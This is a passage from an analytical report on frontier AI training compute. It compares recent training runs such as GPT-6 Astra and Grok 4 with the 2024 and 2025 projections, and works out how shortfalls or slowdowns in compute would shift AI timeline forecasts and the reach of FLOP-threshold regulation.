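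The shortage of chips has eased since then. By You's estimate, a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs. If those were H100s, they would have been about half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 but only 11% a year later. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, and that the largest known site now has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that site could do about 2e27 FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit numbers.

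Astra also fits the idea of a pause. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". You had expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Astra's total training compute may have reached that level sooner, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of it was pre-training.

The other reading is that developers have permanently changed how they use compute. Serving hundreds of millions of customers and running many more experiments now take chips that could go to the final training run. Epoch AI notes that shortages of good pre-training data and of tasks for reinforcement learning could also limit final runs for longer than it expects. In that case, the largest run would keep growing, but more slowly than total capacity.

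OpenAI's runs give this second reading some support. The cluster for GPT-4.5 was probably 20% to 50% of the company's capacity in mid-2024, assuming that capacity grew steadily that year. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and the company has added capacity since. Unless OpenAI used far more than 100,000 GPUs, its largest run so far took a smaller share of its chips than GPT-4.5 did.

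A breakdown of Astra's compute by stage would help distinguish between the two explanations. If Astra used several times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4.5, then pre-training compute is growing again. If most of the increase went to reinforcement learning, total training compute is growing again, but pre-training compute may not be.

It would also help to know how often developers pre-train a new model from scratch. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at its Texas site on the same generation of chips. Artificial Analysis says Astra's training data runs to April 2026. That recent cut-off could reflect either a new pre-training run or an existing model updated with newer text.

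OpenAI's next large cluster may offer a clearer test of whether growth has only paused. According to PC Gamer, Huang said there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. Used together for 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many Blackwell GPUs could do 3.1e27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI devotes most of them to one model, the case for a pause becomes much stronger. If it divides them among experiments, several smaller models and customers, the largest run will be a poorer measure of how much compute the company uses to improve its AI.

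## Are the projections made in 2024 and 2025 being met?

The projections that assumed growth of 2x to 3.5x a year are roughly on track. A March 2024 projection by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, came within a factor of 1.5 of the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025. The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, assumed faster growth and was about eight times too high by February 2026. Forecasts of how many models would pass 1e26 FLOP also look too high, although developers disclose too little for a reliable count.

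### The largest run, year by year

Scharre (2024) made the CNAS projection in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*. He started from 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2022, the year OpenAI finished training it. In his first version, compute keeps doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year. In the second, spending growth slows each year, and chips improve more slowly from 2027. He described both as projections of stated assumptions, not predictions.

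In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) instead used the supply of chips to forecast the training compute of the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*.

| Year | Scharre, past trend (FLOP) | Scharre, with limits (FLOP) | Dean (FLOP) | Largest run completed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3e26 | 1.8e26 | n/a | GPT-4.5, 2.1e26 |
| 2025 | 7.4e26 | 4.4e26 | 1e27 by May | Grok 4, 5e26 |
| 2026 | 2.4e27 | 1.1e27 | 4e27 by February | GPT-6 Astra, perhaps 8e26 to 3e27 |
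| 2027 | 8.0e27 | 2.6e27 | 2e28 by March | n/a |

Scharre published figures for 2024 and 2027. The values for the years in between follow his doubling time in the first version and a straight line on a logarithmic scale in the second.

Scharre's trend figure for 2024 closely matches the record only if we use the higher of Epoch's two figures for GPT-4.5 and date runs by when training ended. By release date, the record at the end of 2024 was still Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP, less than a quarter of Scharre's trend figure. In 2025, Grok 4's compute fell between the two versions of Scharre's projection. Astra's compute is too uncertain to show which version is more accurate.

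The two versions will be easier to tell apart in 2027. To match the trend version by August of that year, five years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, training compute would have to grow 3.8x a year from Grok 4's level, compared with only 2.2x for the limited version. The projected slowdown in chip improvement doesn't start until 2027, so the data so far are a test only of Scharre's assumption about spending.

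His cost projection has also held up. If the cost of the largest training run starts at $50 million for GPT-4 and doubles every 9.7 months, it reaches about $650 million in 2025. Grok 4 probably cost $350 million to $700 million to train.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) reached the bolder conclusion that AGI would arrive by 2027, partly by adding up orders of magnitude. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), judged three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has little bearing on the compute trend.

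### Why the runs in AI 2027 are late

Dean multiplied the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share of it, then by the share of that company's chips used for training. For the run that was due to end in February 2026, he assumed 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide, a company share of 9% and a training share of 40%. Over seven months at 30% utilisation, that gives

$$(1.8 \times 10^{7} \times 0.09 \times 0.4) \times (1.84 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s}) \times 10^{15} \times 0.3 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{27}$$

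which he rounded to 4e27 FLOP. The largest known run at the time was Grok 4, at 5e26. Even the most generous estimate for Astra, which came out seven months later, is only 3.1e27.

The first two inputs were good. A 9% share of 18 million chips is 1.6 million, close to the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The training share is the likelier source of the error. Astra's 100,000 GPUs were equivalent to about 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, far below the forecast 40%. Dean called his figures for chip production and distribution informed, but described the split of compute within a company as a best guess.

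Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026. They found that quantitative measures as a whole had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no run had used more compute than GPT-4.5, but they stressed that their uncertainty was extremely wide.

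That guess conflicts with Epoch's estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4.5. If Lifland and Kokotajlo are right, training compute fell short of the scenario's first target, 1e27 FLOP by May 2025, by more than the factor of two that Epoch's figures imply. Dean put OpenAI's large 2024 pre-training run at about 3e26 FLOP, which would make the shortfall about threefold.

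Another review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, called the scenario's first model increasingly plausible, but acknowledged that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Both statements can be true if the first is based on what AI systems can do, but neither supports the compute forecast.

Developers are also very unlikely to meet the next target, 2e28 FLOP by March 2027. At 40% utilisation, the 400,000 Blackwell GPUs that Huang mentioned would take about 19 months to do that much computation with 16-bit numbers, or more than nine months with 8-bit numbers.

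### How many models have passed 1e26 FLOP?

Two groups forecast the number of models above fixed compute thresholds, mainly to help regulators judge how many models their rules would cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first projected the total compute used for AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1x a year, a weighted average that gives Dean's rate of 3.4x three times the weight of the 6.3x they measured for 2017 to 2023. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in past years.

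Epoch AI started from the largest training run, whose compute grows 4.6x a year in the median scenario, and placed other models below it according to the historical distribution. The two other scenarios vary investment, the total number of models and how many are close to the frontier.

| Models above | By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval | Epoch AI, median scenario | Known or likely models |
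|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | n/a | 33 by mid-2025, plus up to 22 uncertain |
| 1e26 FLOP | 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | about 10 | 4 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 | about 6 by September |
| 1e27 FLOP | 2026 | 2 (0 to 5) | n/a | none confirmed |

The forecast for the 1e25 FLOP threshold seems to have been about right, based on the counts in Epoch AI's list. The list has only two models with estimates above 1e26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Counting Grok 4, and GPT-4.5 if its higher estimate is used, brings the total for 2025 to four, and adding Astra and probably Claude Mythos makes six. If Grok 4 reused Grok 3's base model, Epoch would count the two as one, which would lower the total.

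The count of six is well below both forecasts for the end of 2026. It is also below Epoch's conservative scenario, which has 10 models, and its aggressive scenario, which has 80. But the true number is almost certainly higher. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is only 5% of the capacity that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had the least of the five large developers that Epoch compared. Any of the five could have trained several models above 1e26 FLOP without outsiders being able to confirm it. Reaching the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval would require six of these unconfirmed models, which is plausible, while reaching their median would require 18.

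The forecasters' own checks were limited tests of their projections. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from those years. They estimated that 23 models would be above 1e25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the actual 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data. They also relied on Dean for their assumption that 40% of compute goes to training. If running experiments and serving customers use a growing share of the world's chips, training compute will grow more slowly than total compute, and their later counts will be too high.

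The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks forecasters whether a developer will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers plan to decide the answer from Epoch's database or similar estimates, so forecasters must predict both whether a developer will do such a training run and whether outsiders will be able to recognise it.

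### How much longer can runs get?

Longer training runs can probably add to compute growth for only another year or so. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier language model runs will reach that limit around May 2027 if training time keeps growing 1.4x a year.

To find the limit, Epoch weighs the training time a developer loses by starting later against the better chips and methods available by then. It assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and that chips deliver 1.35x as much computing per dollar each year, so the same money buys about 4x as much effective compute a year later. In a simple version of this model, the best length is

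$$L = \frac{12}{\ln(3 \times 1.35)} \approx 8.6\ \text{months}$$

which matches Epoch's median. Faster progress makes long runs less attractive. If algorithms improved 6x a year, the formula would give less than six months, and at 2x a year it would give about twelve.

The date is much less certain than the formula makes it seem. Epoch's 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its interval for the date when runs reach that limit is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already. In its forecast of model counts, Epoch assumed that the length of the largest run would grow much more slowly, starting at 100 days and increasing by about 13% a year. At that rate, runs would take about eight years to reach 8.6 months.

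Developers could make up for the loss by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites. They can also add new chips partway through a run, so Epoch no longer treats growing budgets as a strong reason to delay starting one.

### Chips, data centres and power

The growth in newly sold computing power has slowed from about 6x a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into wide use, to about 2.5x since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the largest run uses a constant share of new chips and runs lengthen 1.4x a year, training compute grows

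$$2.5 \times 1.4 = 3.5\text{x a year}$$

and only 2.5x once runs stop getting longer. To sustain 5x after that, the largest run's share of the world's new computing power would have to double every year.

Dean expected supply to grow at a similar pace, with the world's stock of AI computing power growing 2.25x a year to reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. He expected chip production to grow 1.65x a year and chip efficiency 1.35x. He thought production would be held back by advanced packaging, which connects processors to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers were not yet a constraint, because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. After 2027, he expected wafer shortages to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year.

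A company can grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, and OpenAI's capacity grew 4.1x a year from 2023 to 2025. A company cannot outgrow the world's supply for long, and Dean projected that the leading company would already have 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Data centres limit how much of that power a developer can apply to one run at a single site. Epoch's dashboard now puts the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about twice the figure in the earlier estimate of the largest site. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The table gives what each could do at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, next to a line that grows 4x a year from GPT-4:

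| Site and starting date | 90-day run (FLOP) | 4x line when it ends | 8.6-month run (FLOP) | 4x line when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 4.6e27 | 4.5e27 | 1.3e28 | 9e27 |
| Hyperion, January 2028 | 1.1e28 | 2.3e28 | 3.3e28 | 4.5e28 |

A 90-day run on Colossus 2 could bring the record back to the 4x line if SpaceXAI used the whole site for one model. Hyperion would fall short of the line even with an 8.6-month run, unless Meta used 8-bit numbers or added chips elsewhere. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a site for a run in late 2028 has to be under construction by about now.

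Epoch considers power the tightest constraint through 2030. Its first median scenario put the cost of the cluster for the largest run in 2030 at about $300 billion, but it lowered this to $200 billion because the total power demand looked unrealistic. Even with the lower figure, training all notable models would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, up from 1 gigawatt in 2026. That is half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch expects AI to use worldwide. Dean's forecast is more aggressive, at 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

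### From here to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI concluded, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Reaching that level by the middle of 2030 would take growth of 3.3x a year from Grok 4. Other projections imply anything from 2.1x to 3.5x:

| Projection for 2030 | Compute (FLOP) | Growth a year from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, with limits | 1.9e28 | 2.1x |
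| An outside analyst's projection, 2026 (pre-training only) | 1e29 | 2.9x |
| Epoch AI's feasible run, 2024 | 2e29 | 3.3x |
| Scharre, past trend | 2.8e29 | 3.5x |
| 5x a year from Grok 4 | 1.6e30 | 5x |

The 2026 projection is useful because the analyst worked out the compute for each year from the power and chips that a leading company might have. It gives 1.3e27 FLOP for a 2026 model, 2e28 for 2028 and 2.2e29 for 2031. Growth is therefore

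$$\left(\frac{2 \times 10^{28}}{1.3 \times 10^{27}}\right)^{1/2} \approx 3.9\text{x a year}$$

until 2028, and then

$$\left(\frac{2.2 \times 10^{29}}{2 \times 10^{28}}\right)^{1/3} \approx 2.2\text{x a year}$$

Most of this slowdown comes from slower growth in available power. The power available for the largest pre-training run is projected to rise tenfold between the 2026 and 2028 models, from 0.3 to 3 gigawatts, but less than fourfold from 2028 to 2031. If compute grew 5x a year from its projected 2026 level, in 2030 it would be 8 times higher than projected, and in 2031 it would be 18 times higher.

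The projection may still be generous. It assumes that developers pre-train in 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips process 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit numbers. Earlier Nvidia chips processed them only twice as fast, so part of the later growth would come from less precise arithmetic. Training data is also a problem. The analyst assumes that a developer has 200 trillion different tokens, but a 2028 model of the most efficient design would need about 900 trillion, so the developer would have to repeat data and make the model larger than is ideal. Epoch was more optimistic in 2025 and thought data was unlikely to limit scaling before 2030.

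Growth of 5x a year until 2030 looks infeasible without a large change in supply. A run of 1.6e30 FLOP would occupy about 180 million H100-equivalents for 8.6 months, almost twice the world stock that Dean projects for the end of 2027. If computing per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, the cost of the largest run would have to rise 3.4x a year, from $350–700 million for Grok 4 to about $150–300 billion. Scharre thought large companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training. That limit now looks low, since Microsoft and Amazon announced investment budgets of $80 billion and $100 billion for 2025, but those budgets had to pay for much more than a single training run.

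## What would a departure from the trend mean for forecasts of AI progress?

One training run below the trend would push back the dates in compute-based forecasts by months, while a lasting fall in the growth rate would push them back by years. Whether AI would improve more slowly is less certain. The best models improved faster after 2024 even though their training compute was growing slowly. However, their developers' total compute was still growing fast.

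### From a shortfall to a delay

Suppose compute has been growing by a factor *g* a year and the largest run comes in *s* times below the trend. If growth then continues at the old rate, every later compute milestone is late by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

If training compute grows 5x a year, a threefold shortfall amounts to a delay of about eight months, and a tenfold shortfall to a delay of 17 months. The delay is longer when growth is slower, so at 2.5x a year a threefold shortfall amounts to 14 months.

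A lasting fall in growth is more serious because the delay keeps getting longer. If growth drops from *g* to *h*, a milestone that was due in *T* years takes

$$T' = T \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln h}$$

With growth of 2.5x instead of 5x, a milestone due in four years takes seven, and one due in ten years takes almost eighteen.

Some analysts expect this kind of lasting slowdown. Epoch AI argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next step. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would then take two decades, until about 2050, which is equivalent to growth falling from 5x to about 2.2x a year.

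Delays look shorter in effective compute if algorithms keep improving. At 3x a year, the rate for algorithmic progress in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute grows 15x a year when training compute grows 5x. A threefold shortfall in one run then costs five months instead of eight. The table shows the delays when growth in training compute falls from 5x to 2.5x a year:

| Length of slowdown | Training compute | Effective compute, algorithms still improve 3x a year | Effective compute, algorithms slow in proportion |
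|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, then growth recovers | 10 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Permanent, milestone due in 4 years | 3.0 years | 1.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Permanent, milestone due in 10 years | 7.6 years | 3.4 years | 7.6 years |

In the last column, algorithmic progress falls from 3x to 1.9x a year, and using effective compute no longer has any benefit. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether algorithms would keep improving at the old rate if compute grew more slowly.

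### How timeline models use compute

In older models, such as Cotra's and Davidson's, slower compute growth directly delays the year when a developer can afford to train advanced AI. Newer models start from the measured performance of AI systems and estimate how it changes with compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

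Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments, and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research and development compute, the model reduces to

$$\text{growth of horizon} = c \times \text{growth of research compute}$$

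where *c* is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. On this scale, half of 5x a year is 2.2x, not 2.5x. For OpenAI, the two quantities had grown at nearly the same rate, so *c* is close to one, and ten times the research compute goes with a horizon about ten times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If AI could do that, slower compute growth would matter much less.

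To test the first equation, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's size matched its training data. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

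Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press. In those projections, compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that the slowdown would delay an AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one with the same horizon at 80% reliability by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because more of the progress needed has to happen after growth slows.

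They also tested two of their assumptions. Including the number of researchers hardly changed the result: halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing returns to diminish as models get larger mattered much more, increasing the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

The assumption of steady horizon growth is already in doubt. Epoch AI finds that horizon growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024, and forecasters now often use a doubling time of about four months for the period since then. If horizon growth speeds up while compute growth doesn't, the ratio between the two can't be constant. The dates in the forecast may therefore be too late, even if slower compute growth would still cause a delay.

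The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extrapolates METR's horizon, but it makes the horizon depend on effective compute and lets AI speed up research. Experiments, human labour and AI labour all contribute to better algorithms. The model replaced the one behind the *AI 2027* scenario and moved the median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a company's whole programming staff, from January 2027 to December 2031. The change has four main causes:

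| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI doing research before that point | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading project's compute and workforce | 1 year |
| Limits on compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Other parameters | 1 year |

Compute accounts for up to two of the five years. The assumed shape of the horizon trend matters more. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, prefers a trend in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the trend is instead steadily exponential and his other settings stay the same, the forecast date for full automation of coding is five years later, in 2034.

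The two models differ most on what happens after AI takes over research. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, better judgement about which experiments to run is enough by itself to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility. A compute slowdown before automation delays progress in both models, but in some of the AI Futures simulations a slowdown after automation would have little effect.

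### Faster progress with slow growth in training compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, it rose only 6 points a year.

Greater training compute probably explains little of the faster rate. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on the same data, so the version with 405 billion parameters took about 51 times as much compute as the one with 8 billion. It scores 13.6 points higher, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, compute growth of 5x a year would add 5.6 points a year. Growth of 1.6x a year, the most that compute for the typical leading model grew in the two and a half years after GPT-4, would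 add less than 2. These figures are rough because the smallest model's score is very uncertain and the last sixfold increase in compute added only 3.5 points.

DeepSeek's models show more clearly what post-training can do. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model based on it, scored 139.7 less than a month later. That 6.6-point gain is more than a year's progress at the rate for non-reasoning models, and it required no new pre-training run.

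But some of the gain comes from the extra compute that a reasoning model like R1 uses each time it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers increased both kinds of compute within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. It found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks and no outside tools. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch had only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change there.

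Reasoning models don't fully explain the timing either. Epoch's separate analysis of the index dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. Other improvements may have started the acceleration, or the estimated date may be imprecise.

Another possible cause is that developers ran more experiments, since their total compute kept growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of this spending pays for experiments that show developers how to train a better model with less compute.

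These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the speed-up came from post-training gains that took little compute, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of a model's training compute. Kokotajlo expected this slowdown to start around the end of 2025. The index did not show it by June 2026, when the top score was 7.4 points higher than six months earlier, a rate of about 15 points a year. If the main cause was the compute used to run models, the supply of chips for running them matters more than the size of the largest training run. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

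If experiments were the main cause of the faster progress, that progress is consistent with the view that AI progress depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues use total research compute in their model, so slow growth in the compute used for final training runs would not by itself refute the model. The index shows that the best models can improve quickly without large increases in their own training compute, but not what would happen if a developer's total compute budget stopped growing.

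### Would algorithmic progress slow as well?

A shortage of compute could slow algorithmic progress. Researchers would run fewer experiments, and some of the improvements they found might help only in larger training runs.

The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use to include research labour suggest that compute for experiments has about a third as much influence on horizon growth as compute for training. The first effect would then make the total effect of a slowdown about a third larger than the direct effect alone. In their main model, where experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, this indirect effect is nearly as large as the direct one.

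Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied the second effect. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithmic progress had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find where the savings came from, they removed improvements such as better optimisers from a small transformer one at a time. Most improvements had cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to a transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual savings.

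The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, across a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that the transformer's advantage would be 352-fold at about 1.3e22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023.

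This and the better split between model size and data that Hoffmann's team found in 2022 together account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers might also miss the best ideas, because an improvement that matters at large scale can look unimportant in a small test.

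The evidence for this is still limited. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, and small errors in the fitted slopes would change it greatly. Most of the effect comes from one design change in 2017. The experiments didn't cover improvements in training data or anything developed after 2023.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, used data on published models and reached a different conclusion. Changes in the scaling exponents over time, one way an algorithm could help large models more than small ones, explained very little of the progress. In historical data, though, larger models are usually also newer, so a statistical fit has trouble separating the effects of scale and time. Controlled experiments are better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows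 with scale, but they don't show that more recent improvements work the same way.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) expresses the disagreement as a line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute:

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{compute}) + b$$

Better algorithms that raise the intercept *b* help every developer by the same amount, regardless of compute budget. If they raise the slope *k* instead, the benefit grows with the budget, so a developer whose compute stops growing misses part of it.

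Whether a slowdown counts twice also depends on how the forecaster measured algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow larger but include no new inventions. When compute grows 4.1x a year, the efficiency of these models rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary transformers. If compute grew only 2.5x a year, the first figure would fall to about 37% and the second would stay at zero. A forecaster who multiplies compute growth by a historical rate of algorithmic progress, such as 3x a year, should therefore lower both the compute growth and the 3x in a slowdown, because part of the 3x came from growing compute. A forecaster who extrapolates the performance of current transformers has already included that part and shouldn't subtract it again.

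A departure from the trend would matter most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, automated researchers could produce much better algorithms, but developers would not get most of the benefit until they had enough chips.

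### Runs above the trend

If a training run uses *s* times as much compute as the trend predicts, and later runs grow from that new level, later milestones arrive earlier by the same ln(*s*)/ln(*g*) years. But if the developer reached that size only by putting an unusually large share of its chips into one model, the next runs may fall back to the old trend, and the forecast shouldn't change.

Some large training runs only catch up with the trend after a pause. Compute grew at a rate of 6.7x a year from the previous record to Grok 3, but Grok 3 was barely above a line that starts at GPT-4 and grows 5x a year. Comparing a new record with the long-term line avoids mistaking a catch-up for faster growth.

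A run can also be above the trend without producing the best model. The table compares four of the largest runs with the highest index score at the time:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Highest score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 6.4e25 or 2.1e26 | 137.6 | o1, 142.7 |
| Grok 3, version of April 2025 | 4.6e26 | 139.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 |
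| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5e26 | 146.9 | o3-pro, 147.5 |

None of the four led the index, though Grok 4's gap is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 with a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, yet V3 scores four points higher than Llama 3.1 405B. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores rise with compute but that newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same amount. A large run with outdated methods can therefore easily produce a lower-scoring model than a smaller, newer run.

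It may be too early to call such a run wasted. Three months after Grok 3, Grok 4 scored almost eight points higher with only about 9% more compute by Epoch's estimates. If xAI built Grok 4 on the same base model, much of the original compute proved useful once better post-training was available.

An above-trend training run is good evidence of faster progress when its model clearly outperforms contemporary models trained with less compute. The evidence is stronger if rivals soon train models with similar amounts of compute, because that suggests developers again find larger runs worth the money. If a run sets a compute record but its model doesn't outperform the others, it mainly shows that the developer could afford the run.

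### Updating on one new estimate

A single new estimate should usually change a forecast only a little, because it may be wrong by more than the departure it seems to reveal. Suppose that the largest runs normally fall within a factor *a* of the trend, and that the estimate has a margin of a factor *b*. If both kinds of error are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the estimate should get a weight of

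$$w = \frac{(\ln a)^2}{(\ln a)^2 + (\ln b)^2}$$

and the trend should get the rest. The table assumes that *a* is 3 and that a new estimate is three times below a trend of 5x a year. The margins are those that Epoch attaches to its confidence labels:

| Label | Margin | Weight on the estimate | Likely true shortfall | Delay | Time for growth of 2.5x to exceed the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
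| Confident | 3x | 50% | 1.7x | 4 months | 1.6 years |
| Likely | 10x | 19% | 1.2x | 1.5 months | 3.3 years |
| Speculative | 31x | 9% | 1.1x | under 1 month | 5.0 years |

The new estimate would imply a delay of eight months if taken at face value, but with a "Speculative" label, it should move the forecast by less than one month.

The last column shows how slowly a change in the growth rate becomes visible. If growth slowed from 5x to 2.5x a year, the largest run would fall another factor of two below the trend each year. The gap would take more than three years to exceed the margin of a single "Likely" estimate. Several estimates would reveal the change sooner, but only if their errors are independent.

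Forecasters can learn more from evidence about the causes of growth. If a low estimate coincides with falling compute budgets or weak chip sales, a lasting slowdown is more likely. If total spending is still growing quickly, the developer may have used its chips for other work. OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year and chip performance per dollar is improving 1.49x a year, which implies that its total compute is growing about 4.5x a year. A small final training run would therefore be weak evidence that the company is short of compute.

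### What a shift means for fixed thresholds

A rule with a fixed FLOP threshold covers more models every year as long as compute grows, and slower growth only postpones this. Kumar and Manning project that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For 1e26 FLOP, the level used in California, Epoch AI gives three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Cost of the cluster for the largest run | Models that year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total models above 1e26 FLOP |
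|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

Dozens of models pass the threshold even in the conservative scenario, where investment stops growing once developers finish the clusters already under construction. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

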